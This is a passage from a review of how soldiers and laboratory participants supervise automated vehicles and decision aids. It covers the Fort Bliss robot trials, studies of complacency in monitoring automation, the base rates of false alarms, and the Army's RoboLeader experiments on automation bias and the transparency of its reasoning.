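| Share of the time the soldier was in control | 100 percent | 53 percent | 56 percent |
| Time the soldier was in control | 16.7 minutes | 12.6 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Average time at an obstacle | 19.6 seconds | 26.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds |
| Part of that time standing still | Almost none | 2.8 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
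| Average distance from the ideal path at obstacles | 1.2 metres | 1.2 metres | 2.3 metres |
| Detour to read a sign | 184 seconds | 226 seconds | 259 seconds |
| Part of the detour standing still | 3 seconds | 27 seconds | 10 seconds |

Alban and colleagues wrote that autonomy cut the task of driving by 45 percent. That is about right as a share of each run, but runs with autonomy took longer. With remote driving as backup, the soldier spent about four minutes (25 percent) less at the controls than in a fully remote run, while the mission took seven minutes longer. With the waypoint, the soldier spent about 17 percent less time at the controls.

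These shares also give a rough measure of fan-out, the number of robots that one person can operate. If one robot occupies a soldier for 53 percent of the time, the formula gives

fan-out = (NT + IT) ÷ IT = 1 ÷ 0.53 = 1.9

so one soldier could not have run two of these robots on this course, even if they had never needed help at the same moment. The course was unusually demanding, with a planned manoeuvre about every two and a half minutes, and a follower on a clear road would need far less help. The result is more relevant to the Army's new trucks when they drive to waypoints on their own, since the Fort Bliss robot followed a planned route and not another vehicle's tracks.

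### Trouble with the waypoint

The robot stopped less with the adjustable waypoint than when the soldier had to switch to remote driving, as the designers had hoped. But it also spent the longest at obstacles and strayed almost twice as far from the ideal path. Soldiers said they were "fighting the bot" and that it was slow to respond.

Alban and colleagues blamed this mainly on training. The soldiers had only half a day in the classroom and the vehicle, and many did not understand that the robot would choose its own route to the point. All 13 were also tank crewmen who had trained as drivers and were used to controlling a vehicle directly. This explanation is plausible, and it also means that remote driving had an advantage, because it used skills the soldiers already had.

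The dimensions of the course are another possible explanation. The soldier could not place the waypoint less than 20 metres ahead, but the slalom cones were 15 metres apart. The soldier therefore had to place the waypoint beyond the next cone and let the robot choose a path past a cone it could not detect. More training would help a soldier anticipate this, but would not allow a closer waypoint or improve the robot's sensors.

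The measure of error may also have favoured remote driving, because the "ideal" path was one that an expert had driven by remote control. More importantly, Alban and colleagues do not report how many cones the robot hit, which would have been the most direct evidence of failures in supervision. A soldier who guided the robot neatly through nine sets of cones and overlooked the tenth could still have a low average error. They also planned to count how often soldiers took over, but published only the share of time soldiers spent in control.

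### Questions over the headphones

To find out how much attention the soldiers had to spare, the researchers asked them 12 questions over headphones during each run, six at obstacles and six between them. Some questions were about the present, such as "What is the current heading of the XUV?" (XUV was the Army's name for the robot). Others were about the recent past, such as the direction of the last deviation from the route, or the future, such as how long it would take to reach a particular area. These three kinds of question match noticing, understanding and foreseeing, the three parts of situation awareness.

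| Average accuracy (out of 1) and response time | Remote driving | Autonomy, remote driving as backup | Autonomy, adjustable waypoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 0.83, 7.4 seconds | 0.81, 9.4 seconds | 0.76, 9.0 seconds |
| Understanding | 0.74, 8.2 seconds | 0.73, 9.6 seconds | 0.69, 9.3 seconds |
| Foreseeing | 0.79, 11.3 seconds | 0.69, 8.8 seconds | 0.68, 12.8 seconds |

All six accuracy scores with autonomy were slightly lower than the score for remote driving. They should have been higher if autonomy had freed attention for the questions. Most of the differences could be chance. The only statistically significant difference was that soldiers took longer to answer questions about the future with the waypoint than in the other two modes. The drop in accuracy on those questions was close to significant (p = 0.09), but with 13 soldiers, the experiment could easily have missed a real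 drop.

Alban and colleagues suggested a good reason for the result, which is that most questions were about the robot. A soldier steering the robot already knows where it is heading, but one who has let it drive itself has to search the screen for the answer. Soldiers might have done better with autonomy on questions about people or objects beside the road, as the CAST figure would suggest.

For a lead crew, however, knowledge of the vehicle is what matters. The results of the two experiments are compatible if automation lets people look elsewhere but leaves them knowing less about the vehicle. Neither experiment tested this directly, because the CAST accounts cover only what soldiers saw outside the truck, and the Fort Bliss questions were mostly about the robot. The Army researchers thought a display that made the important information stand out would reduce this loss of knowledge.

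### What the soldiers thought

The soldiers filled in the Task Load Index after each run. Their ratings of mental demand, physical demand, time pressure and effort did not differ significantly between the modes. With the waypoint, they were more frustrated and thought they had performed worse. Their answers to a second questionnaire, on how well they understood the situation, did not differ significantly, but the researchers suspected that the soldiers had not understood its scale.

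In interviews at the end, the 13 soldiers rated remote driving nine out of ten, the robot's autonomy seven and the waypoint four. All of them said they would have used both remote driving and the autonomy in the field. Only four would have used the waypoint, and only if it worked better.

The soldiers had sensible reasons for wanting autonomy despite the slower runs. They thought it would suit long distances, such as convoys, and leave them free to look for bombs. They did not think that one person could drive a robot remotely and do anything else properly. They said autonomy freed their attention, as Hasse later reported from Lockheed Martin's tests, but their answers to the spoken questions had not improved. The benefit may appear only when the robot needs little help, or people may feel less busy without taking in more.

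The soldiers and the robot also treated different things as obstacles. Soldiers will sometimes drive over a bush to stay hidden, while the robot would go around it and might give away its position. The robot did not treat water as an obstacle. A supervisor may therefore have to intervene even when the automation is working as its engineers intended.

### Short runs and expected failures

The Fort Bliss soldiers knew they would have to intervene, because the researchers had told them to take over at obstacles and cued them during the run about which mode to use. By the sixth run, a soldier had already been over the course five times. The experiment was therefore a reasonable test of how well people correct a robot once they know it needs correcting, but a much weaker test of whether they would notice an unexpected fault.

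At Fort Bliss, a planned event occurred about every two and a half minutes. In a working convoy with nine followers that met the Army's 2015 requirement, serious faults would occur about once in 56 hours, roughly 1,300 times less often. No run lasted much longer than 25 minutes on average, so the experiment also could not show the decline in monitoring that laboratory researchers find over longer periods.

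The researchers worked for the Army laboratories and contractors that had worked on the technology, so they had a reason to present it well. Their measurements are more believable because they reported that their new waypoint did worse than remote driving. Their prediction that a better version would give "a significant advantage" is less convincing because they had not tested one.

### The Marine Corps cargo trucks

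The Fort Bliss experiment had one soldier and one robot, so it could not show whether one person can supervise several vehicles. In 2010, the Marine Corps began a project to study that question. The Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory and the Joint Ground Robotics Enterprise, a Pentagon robotics office, paid Oshkosh Defense and Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center to automate two standard Marine Corps cargo trucks.

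Zych, Silver and colleagues describe two hypotheses, that unmanned trucks would protect Marines by keeping them further from ambushes and roadside bombs, and that one operator could control several trucks, so the same number of people could move more supplies. The engineers wanted the trucks to fit into ordinary crewed convoys without getting in the way. They built a custom operator interface, a training programme for it and a realistic convoy simulation, which let them develop the system faster.

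In the final experiment, the researchers assessed how well the training worked for people who had never operated the trucks. They also ran the unmanned trucks through a range of scenarios and compared them with a fully crewed convoy. This comparison suited the Army's purposes better than either of the earlier experiments because it could show whether the convoy as a whole got worse. That can happen even when soldiers spot more bombs or a robot finishes a course faster, for example because everyone has to wait for a truck that has stopped.

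The summary by Zych and colleagues gives no figures for how the novices or the convoys performed, so it does not establish that either hypothesis was right. Even with figures, two trucks would be a weak test of the second hypothesis. If the operator does nothing else, replacing two drivers with one operator saves one person. Nine unmanned trucks would save eight people, but only if one operator can keep up with all nine, which success with two would not show. The engineers were also testing a system they had built, and an independent team might have chosen harder scenarios or added faults that the operators did not expect.

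The first hypothesis depends partly on speed. If three crewed trucks carry six people on a one-hour trip, their total exposure to danger is six person-hours. If two of the trucks are unmanned and the third carries a driver, a commander and an operator, the exposure falls to three person-hours. But if supervising the trucks slows the convoy as much as the first autonomous mode slowed the robot at Fort Bliss, by 42 percent, the trip takes 1.42 hours and the exposure is about 4.3 person-hours. The reduction in exposure is then 29 percent instead of 50, and each of the three people is in danger for longer.

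## Laboratory experiments on monitoring automation that rarely fails

Unlike the soldiers at Fort Bliss, a lead crew on a supply run would not know even roughly when a robot would need their help. Psychologists have studied this harder kind of supervision in the laboratory. In their best-known experiment, people with other work to do missed about two-thirds of the failures of an automated system whose reliability never changed, while people whose only task was to watch the system were very good at catching them.

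### The 1993 experiment

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people operate a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in two experiments. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had already described the main experiment, which involved 24 people aged 19 to 43, in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a report for the US Navy.

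Each person did three tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, switched pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at a set level, and watched four gauges showing temperature and pressure. Software did most of the gauge monitoring.

A simulated malfunction pushed a gauge's pointer off centre sixteen times in every ten minutes. If the software detected the malfunction, a red light came on and the software corrected the gauge in four seconds. If it did not, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key before the gauge reset itself. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but also warned them that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to respond to any malfunction it did not detect.

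The software detected 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block (87.5 percent) for six participants and nine of the 16 (56.25 percent) for another six. For the other 12, it alternated between these two rates every ten minutes.

Everyone worked four 30-minute sessions. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten-minute block, but in every later block the people with the alternating software caught significantly more of the failures. After the fourth block they were catching more than 80 percent, while the people with the unchanging software caught about a third. The groups had been equally good at spotting malfunctions when they practised without the software. They also did equally well with the joystick and the fuel, so the better group had not simply neglected its other work.

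For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the software off without warning. The people who were used to unchanging software caught more malfunctions than before, but still fewer than the other group.

Poor monitoring wastes much of the benefit of having a person there. Software that detects 87.5 percent of malfunctions, backed up by someone who catches a third of the rest, detects

87.5 + 12.5 ÷ 3 = 91.7 percent

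of them in all. If the person caught 80 percent of the rest, the total would be 97.5 percent, and fewer than a third as many malfunctions would get through.

Parasuraman and his co-authors explained the result with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a view of a device when they first encounter it, and that routine strengthens this view. Software that always behaves the same way gives them no reason to revise it. In line with this, the researchers found no significant difference between people whose software was consistently good and people whose software was consistently poor. But each of these groups had only six people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference. When researchers at the University of Toronto repeated it in 2004, also with 24 people, those with consistently good software caught fewer failures than any other group. High reliability therefore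 probably makes monitoring worse, as consistency does, and a well-built follower truck would be both reliable and consistent.

### With and without other work

In the other 1993 experiment, people had only the gauges to watch. They detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the software's reliability was constant or alternating.

This is likely because someone with a single task can watch it without neglecting anything else. With three tasks, every look at the gauges takes time away from the joystick, and the target starts to wander almost at once. Since the gauges are nearly always fine, a person soon learns that watching the target is usually more useful than checking them.

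Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, had 96 people monitor several automated displays that were right 70, 85 or 95 percent of the time. Participants were worse at detecting failures when they had more work to do.

Pilots' own reports fit this pattern. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) reviews an analysis of 143 incidents that aviation staff reported between 1986 and 1992. Failure to monitor was the main problem, and the most common reason for it was distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation was a separate, less common category. People may report being busy more readily than being careless, so the true balance could differ. Gawron's example of distraction is an airliner that crashed near Miami in 1972 while its crew were occupied with a landing-gear light and did not notice that they were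 losing height.

A lead driver who also supervises the followers is in much the same position as the participants who used a joystick while monitoring the gauges. The driver must watch the road constantly, and the followers are nearly always fine. A truck commander also has other duties. Only the full-time observer in some road-maintenance convoys resembles the participants who monitored just the gauges. The experiments support giving someone that job, although doing so reduces the labor the automation might save.

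### One failure in a long watch

Even a full-time observer would face a harder task than the laboratory participants. The participants watched for only half an hour at a time, and the software they monitored failed at least twice every ten minutes. With nine follower trucks as reliable as the Army wanted, a serious fault would occur about once every 56 hours, roughly 670 times less often.

Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people are bad at watching for rare events, even when they have nothing else to do. In Norman Mackworth's clock test (1948), people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps and responded when it occasionally jumped twice as far. During the two-hour test, they began to miss more of the jumps after about half an hour. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) concluded from this research that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective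 watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

Grier (2003) reports that signals make up only 2 to 5 percent of the events people see in most laboratory studies of this kind, and that the share may be lower in real jobs. Grier argued that such monitoring takes effort and would therefore tire people like any other hard work, although researchers had traditionally thought of it as dull but undemanding. If so, a lead crew could limit fatigue by changing places. A driver and a commander who both know the two jobs could swap every half hour, though they would have to halt briefly each time.

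Sharpe (2025) argues in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that perfect sustained attention is impossible in principle for humans. The argument is based on theories of attention, so it provides no estimate of how many faults a crew would miss, but it is a reason not to expect training or discipline to eliminate lapses in attention.

In 1996, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman tested how well people notice a rare failure while doing other work. They used the same kind of flight simulation, but the software missed only one malfunction in a half-hour session, in the first ten minutes for some people and in the last ten for others. People doing all three tasks were more likely to miss the failure than people monitoring only the gauges, and they were more likely to miss it late in the session than early.

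This is the closest of the classic experiments to a convoy, but its failure rate of one in 30 minutes is more than a hundred times the rate of one in 56 hours. The participants also knew they were in an experiment, and no one would get hurt if they missed something. Soldiers have much stronger reasons to pay attention, but they would have to do so for a 17-hour run.

Evidence from ordinary roads is less consistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, pooled studies of cars that steer and keep their distance but still need the driver to watch. Some of the studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on, but others did not, and findings on workload also conflicted. The laboratory results show how monitoring can fail, as it did before a test car killed a pedestrian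 in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, but they therefore do not give a failure rate applicable to truck crews.

### Whether a missed failure proves complacency

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise machines, objected in 2000 to calling these results complacency. *Complacency*, an article from the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their view that the behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". Even someone who divides their attention as well as possible will miss some failures, because they cannot look at everything at once. To prove complacency, a researcher has to work out how often a person should look and show that they looked less often.

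A convoy shows how strong this objection is. Suppose that the commander checks each follower once every 60 seconds, and that a follower develops a fault that someone can correct only in the first ten seconds. If the fault starts at a random moment, the chance that a check falls within those ten seconds is

10 ÷ 60 = 1/6

so the commander misses five faults out of six without having skipped a single check. Checking more often helps, but it quickly uses up the commander's time. The table assumes nine followers and two seconds for each look.

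| Each follower checked every | Chance of catching a 10-second fault | Share of the commander's time |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 17 percent | 30 percent |
| 30 seconds | 33 percent | 60 percent |
| 18 seconds | 56 percent | 100 percent |

A commander who did nothing but watch the followers would still miss nearly half of these ten-second faults. At one check a minute, the commander spends almost 17 hours looking at followers for every fault that occurs, and about 100 hours for every fault caught. The same time spent watching the roadside or planning the route would probably do more for the convoy's safety, so it makes sense for the crew to check the followers fairly seldom and leave ten-second faults to the trucks. One check a minute is enough, however, to catch a fault that stays correctable for a minute or more.

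The Toronto researchers tested the objection by tracking where participants looked. They calculated that the best strategy was to look at the gauges about every four seconds. This was true whether the software was good or poor, because its failures came at random and always lasted ten seconds. People with consistently good software looked less often than this, and less often than the other groups, which looks like complacency. But they looked more often as time went on, and by the eighth block they were watching about as efficiently as everyone else. Complacency ought to grow as people get used to reliable software, so the researchers concluded that it did not explain the results.

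The same people still caught fewer failures even after they started looking more often. Apparently they sometimes looked at a gauge without registering what it showed. An eye-tracking camera would therefore not be enough to tell whether a convoy commander was really monitoring the trucks. Sibley, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, recommend measuring an operator's state in several ways at once and adapting the help to the individual.

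The Army could also try to choose crews less prone to the problem. Gawron describes a questionnaire that measures people's potential for complacency with statements such as one about cash machines saving time. In a test with 40 students, those with high scores were worse at monitoring an automated system. But they were also worse at a manual tracking task, and their scores correlated strongly (0.71) with how often they reported everyday lapses such as missing road signs. The questionnaire may largely identify people who are generally inattentive, so a high score gives the Army little reason to reject a commander for trusting machines too much.

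### Taking over after a failure

A crew that notices a fault must then respond to it. Bainbridge, who wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar processes, pointed out that manual skills fade when people don't use them, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". Operators also tend to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

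Lead drivers practise driving all day, but their skills for rescuing a follower, such as steering it by remote control or bringing it back into line after a shutdown, are at risk. A further problem would take years to appear. Bainbridge worried that early automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would lack those skills. The first crews to use the Army's system came from an ordinary truck company. Later crews might never have driven a truck in the middle of a convoy, and would find it harder to imagine what a follower there was facing.

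People also need time to work out what is happening. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A commander who has to rescue the sixth follower may have been thinking about something else until the alarm sounded.

In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris measured how long people took to make decisions after an automated aid failed. Their participants made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that applies the rules a specialist would use. When the program failed, participants who had understood less of the situation took longer to decide by themselves. Those who had kept more control over the decisions lost less of their understanding. Endsley and Kiris thought people lost understanding mainly because they had gone from working out the decisions to passively watching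 a program do it.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch and Wickens, 2013) is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also left people less aware of the situation and worse at coping when the automation failed. The harm was most likely when the automation went from providing information to choosing what to do. In a convoy, steering and braking have to stay automatic, but the crew has time to decide whether to restart a stopped truck. Leaving that decision to them makes each stop somewhat longer, but it keeps them practised at working out why a truck has stopped.

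### Why a good alarm is usually false

An alarm can show the crew where to look. Bainbridge thought people who must quickly notice an unlikely event always need an alarm, and perhaps a second in case the first fails. But if the fault is rare, most alarms will be false even when the equipment is very accurate.

Take the convoy with one serious fault in 56 hours, or 3,360 minutes. Suppose that the alarm system tests for a fault once a minute. If there is a fault, the alarm sounds 99 percent of the time, and if there is none, it sounds 1 percent of the time. Bayes' rule gives the probability that there really is a fault when the alarm sounds. It divides the probability of a correct alarm by the probability of any alarm:

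P(fault | alarm) = (0.99 × 1/3,360) ÷ (0.99 × 1/3,360 + 0.01 × 3,359/3,360) = 0.029

Only about one alarm in 35 is real. On a 17-hour run, the crew would hear about ten false alarms, and they would hear a real one on roughly every third run. Half the alarms would be real if the false-alarm rate fell from 1 percent a minute to 0.03 percent, or about one false alarm every 56 hours, which is how often a fault occurs.

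People who have heard dozens of false alarms since the last real one tend to respond more slowly, or to switch the alarm off. How much harm this does depends on what the crew has to do for each alarm. If they only have to look at one truck for ten seconds, ten false alarms take less than two minutes of a 17-hour run, and checking every one is easily worthwhile. But if each alarm requires a five-minute halt, the same ten keep the convoy at a standstill for 50 minutes, possibly under threat. Crews are therefore more likely to keep cooperating with an alarm that first calls for a quick look, and for a halt only if the look confirms the fault.

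The designers could instead make the alarm less sensitive so that it sounds less often. It would then miss more faults, and people are bad at catching those. Foroughi and colleagues found that participants overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. When the alarm misses a fault, no alert draws attention to the truck, and the screen looks normal.

A better solution is to have two different sensors check for the same fault. If each is as accurate as the one above and their errors are independent, the probability that the fault is real rises from 3 percent to about 74 percent when both report it. Requiring both to report a fault would still catch 98 percent of faults. But their errors may not be independent, since a dust cloud that disrupts a laser sensor may also block a camera's view.

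Automation can also hide a fault by correcting for it. If a follower's steering starts to stick, the computer will steer harder to keep the truck on its path, and the screen will show the truck in the right place until the computer can no longer compensate. Bainbridge recommended that automation also monitor for such unusual behaviour. For the follower, that would mean an alarm for unusual steering effort as well as one for leaving the path. She thought automatic systems should fail in an obvious way, which supports using followers that stop when their systems are uncertain.

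Bainbridge argued that a reliable automatic response is essential when a failure leaves the crew only two or three seconds to act. She wrote that engineers should not build the system if they cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

### Sharing the work

The 1993 results suggested another remedy, giving people the automated task back from time to time. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) did this either according to a plan made in advance or depending on how well the person was performing. Both methods improved people's monitoring of the automation. By 2000, *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* could describe the benefit as well established, although psychologists still lacked a strong theory of why it worked.

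Switching a task between a person and software seems to do little harm. In another experiment in the 1992 Navy report, Parasuraman and colleagues had people do a task by hand for ten minutes, leave it to software for ten minutes and then take it back. They found no significant loss of performance afterwards, but each version of the experiment had only six participants.

The same experiment also showed how much people overlook in ten minutes of automation. The researchers programmed occasional irregularities into the software, such as a slow drift of the joystick target, and asked participants to report them at the end of a block. Participants reported 50 percent of the irregularities in tracking, 40 percent in the gauge task and only 25 percent in fuel management.

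In a convoy, giving the task back would mean having the commander drive a follower by remote control for a while. This is practical only on a quiet stretch, because nobody would be watching the other eight trucks. Smaller tasks may be enough, though nobody has tested this with truck crews. The commander could set the gaps by hand before each junction, or compare the mirror with the screen at set times and report any difference to the driver. The task has to require the commander's attention, and Bainbridge warned that keeping a log does not guarantee this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

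### Practising with staged failures

People in the 1993 experiment monitored better when some periods had many failures, but no army would make its trucks less reliable to keep the crews alert. Bainbridge thought it was a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which performance got worse with a computer's help, because the operators still made all the decisions themselves and checking the computer was extra work.

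Staged failures avoid this problem if the crew knows that some faults will be exercises. An instructor could make the screen show a follower drifting when it is not, or stop a follower on a training ground. The difficulty is the same as with alarms. With one exercise an hour and one real fault in 56 hours, only one event in 57 is real, and a crew may start to treat them all as exercises. The crew would need to respond the same way every time, which is reasonable only if the response is quick and safe.

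Staged failures would also let the Army measure what share of serious faults crews notice. This would require a few dozen faults. Waiting for 30 real ones would take about 1,700 hours of driving, while staging one an hour would take 30 hours. The result would probably overstate somewhat how many faults crews notice, since crews who expect a staged failure every hour are likely to watch more closely than crews who expect none.

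Seeing a failure does not always change how people behave. Gawron describes an experiment by Victor Riley in which students could choose whether to let an automated aid do part of a task. They used it no less after it had failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using the aid throughout the period when it was failing. Practice therefore probably has to teach crews how to recognise a fault and respond to it, as well as show them that faults happen.

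Instructors also cannot stage a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge proposed teaching general strategies for diagnosing faults instead of a fixed response to each known one. A crew could practise finding out where a follower is when the screen and the mirror show different positions, whatever the cause. Crews whose trucks fail often would get this practice on the job. As Bainbridge pointed out, the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

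## The Army's simulated convoy and the approval of wrong advice

A lead crew also chooses the convoy's route, and software can help by proposing a new one when there is trouble ahead. But the crew may approve a bad proposal even when the evidence against it is on their screen. The US Army Research Laboratory studied this risk with a simulated convoy of three vehicles. People who received proposals without reasons approved more than half of the wrong ones. Adding a one-line reason cut these wrong approvals by about two-thirds, but most of the improvement disappeared when the software also gave the age of its information.

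Julia Wright first reported the two experiments in a doctoral dissertation, *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (2016). A conference paper, *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016), gives the main result of the first experiment. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes both experiments in full. All three describe the same research, so none is independent confirmation of the others.

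### Earlier tests of RoboLeader

The software, called RoboLeader, plans routes for a team of robots and commands them based on goals set by a person, so the person does not have to give orders to each robot separately.

In *Roboleader*, people who planned routes for a team of ground robots with the software's help still had to keep track of the robots. They detected significantly fewer targets and had significantly worse situation awareness with eight robots than with four. Trucks in a convoy share one road, which should make them easier to monitor than robots on separate routes, but each extra truck still adds to what the supervisor has to watch.

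In another experiment, *Human-Agent Teaming for Robot Management in Multitasking Environments*, people managed routes for their own crewed vehicle, a ground robot and a drone while looking out for threats. They detected more threats when RoboLeader managed the routes partly or wholly by itself. But Wright and colleagues note that more automation did not always help in the earlier studies, and that performance sometimes fell at the highest level of automation. They could not tell whether people had become complacent or had known too little to overrule the software. If people lacked information, giving them RoboLeader's reasons might help.

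### What the display should explain

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) had already proposed a model of what such a display should contain. The model is based on the three parts of situation awareness (noticing, understanding and foreseeing) and covers what a person needs to know about the software for each. The examples in the table are invented.

| Level | What the display shows | Example for a convoy |
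|---|---|---|
| 1 | The software's state, goals and proposed action | "Turn left at the next junction" |
| 2 | Its reasons and the limits it has considered | "Possible bomb ahead; the side road can carry the trucks" |
| 3 | The expected result and how certain it is | "Ten minutes' delay; 80 percent chance that the side road is clear" |

A person has to notice something before they can understand it, but a display can leave out a level of information. For example, a commander with only a few seconds to decide may need the proposal and its likely result but not the reasons.

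The model is meant to help people trust the software as much as it deserves. Good use means approving correct proposals and refusing wrong ones. People who trust the software too much approve wrong proposals, which is called misuse, and people who trust it too little refuse correct ones, which is called disuse. Chen and colleagues did not expect trust to rise when a display explained more, because a person who learns that the software is unreliable should trust it less. They did expect the extra reading to add to the workload.

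Wright and colleagues tested the second level, the reasons. Some of their participants also saw the age of the information, but that is neither a forecast nor a probability, so the experiments provide little evidence about the third level.

### The simulated mission

Each participant supervised a convoy from a desktop computer, in a role close to that of an Army truck commander. The convoy consisted of the participant's own crewed vehicle, an unmanned ground vehicle and a drone. The screen showed a map, four camera views, and messages from RoboLeader and a commander. Participants did not have to steer. They clicked on any hostile people or objects they saw in the camera views and answered the commander's questions. A message arrived about every 30 seconds, and many were meant for other units.

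After about an hour and a half of training, each participant completed three missions of about 30 minutes. In each mission the convoy approached six places where an icon on the map marked a possible danger, such as a bomb or dense fog. RoboLeader proposed a detour every time. Two of the six proposals in each mission were wrong, for a total of six out of 18. The commander told participants by message whether a danger was real or had cleared, so they could always work out the right answer without RoboLeader.

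The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 20:

- **No reason.** RoboLeader only recommended changing the route.
- **Reason.** It added the cause, for example "due to Potential IED" (a roadside bomb).
- **Reason and age.** It also stated how many hours ago it had received the information.

Wright and colleagues recruited 76 people through the University of Central Florida, and 60 finished. Of the 16 who did not, nine had faulty equipment and three were dismissed for falling asleep. Two more people fell asleep in the second experiment. These five were a small share of the 149 recruits, but they fell asleep even though they had a message to read every half-minute and the session lasted only three and a half hours. The results exclude them and so describe only supervisors who stayed awake.

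### One line of explanation

| First experiment, average per person | No reason | Reason | Reason and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals approved, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right proposals refused, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Time to decide | 7.6 seconds | 7.5 seconds | 8.1 seconds |
| Trust in RoboLeader, from 12 to 84 | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| Threats detected | 44 | 45 | 45 |
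| False reports of threats | 20.8 | 16.4 | 17.3 |

Showing the reason made participants better at telling good proposals from bad ones. They approved far fewer wrong proposals (p = 0.001), refused right ones hardly any more often, and took no longer to decide. They improved even though the reason contained no new information. The icon on the map already showed the possible bomb, and the reason only repeated this next to the recommendation, where participants could easily compare it with the commander's messages.

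The number of wrong approvals varied widely between people. Six of the 20 people in the no-reason group approved all six wrong proposals, accounting for 36 of the group's 65 wrong approvals. The other 14 approved about two each. An army could find the crews who approve everything by inserting a few wrong proposals into their training, and it would learn more from that than from a company's average.

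A weakness in the design makes the wrong approvals look worse than they were. The researchers had told participants that the detour was at least as safe as the original route. Approving a needless detour therefore put the convoy in no extra danger, while refusing a necessary one could send it past a bomb. A cautious person might reasonably have approved every proposal, and the researchers would have counted six of those approvals as errors. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that participants had no strong reason to refuse. The figure of 3.25 out of 6 is therefore a poor estimate of how often a crew would approve a dangerous route. The weakness does not explain why the groups differed, since all of them had the same instructions.

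### Complacency, bias or overload

A participant who approves wrong advice may not have read the commander's message, which would be complacency, or may have read it and followed RoboLeader anyway, which would be automation bias. Counting wrong approvals doesn't distinguish between the two. Wright and colleagues treated quick decisions as a sign of complacency, but a participant may also decide quickly because the answer is obvious.

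Eye movements provide better evidence. In *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Complacent Behavior* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues compared where participants looked with how they responded. They concluded that participants who were given no reason for the advice were probably complacent, while those who saw both the reason and the age of the information were probably overwhelmed and had trouble putting it all together.

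Participants may not have known how to use the age, which seems more likely than that one extra number overwhelmed them. The researchers had explained what the age meant but not what to do with it, and they suspected that people found it ambiguous. Some people may have taken "one hour ago" as a sign that the warning was fresh and reliable.

The age of the information could be useful if the crew had a rule for it. If RoboLeader's bomb warning is based on a four-hour-old report and the commander reported the road clear one hour ago, the crew should believe the commander. A display that compared the two times and marked RoboLeader's warning as out of date would probably work better, but nobody tested one in these experiments.

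The participants' trust was a poor guide to how well they supervised. The reason group caught the most errors and trusted RoboLeader least, although only the difference from the reason-and-age group was statistically significant. Since RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time, lower trust was more accurate. If an army asks its crews whether they trust a system, the crews who report the most trust may therefore be the ones who check it least.

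### Workload, awareness and threats

Participants did not rate the work as harder when they were given explanations. Average workload on the NASA questionnaire was 65 out of 100 without a reason, 65 with a reason, and 61 with both a reason and the age of the information. These differences could be due to chance. *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect on Operator Workload* (2016), by Wright, Chen and colleagues, reported that physical measures did not match the questionnaire results and that showing the information's age increased effort. The later full report found no significant differences in pupil size or gaze fixation, but only 36 of the 60 participants had complete eye data. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that reasons add to workload.

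Participants also answered 18 questions per mission about the situation. Some tested whether they had noticed their surroundings, such as "How many Dump trucks have you passed?" Others asked why the convoy was on its current route, or how safe that route would be. The reason-and-age group noticed significantly more of their surroundings than the reason group. Scores for judging the route's safety rose as the explanations grew longer. Participants' understanding of why the convoy was on its route did not change significantly.

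The reason-and-age group knew more about the world outside but still approved more wrong proposals. Wright and colleagues suggest that the group watched the cameras and neglected the route. That is possible, but the simulation paused as soon as a participant acknowledged a proposal, so thinking about the route took almost no time away from the cameras. Any neglect must have happened earlier, when participants should have been reading the commander's messages.

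All three groups detected about the same number of threats. The reason group made significantly fewer false reports than the no-reason group, about 16 compared with 21.

### Knowing about both routes

In the first experiment, participants knew only that the detour was no more dangerous than the original route. In the second, with 60 new participants, the map also showed possible dangers on the detour. RoboLeader's reasons were therefore longer, listing each danger and whether RoboLeader had given it high, medium or low weight. The reason-and-age group saw an age for every item.

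| Average errors per person | No reason | Reason | Reason and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: wrong proposals approved | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| First experiment: right proposals refused | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| First experiment: all errors, out of 18 | 4.10 | 2.24 | 3.40 |
| Second experiment: wrong proposals approved | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
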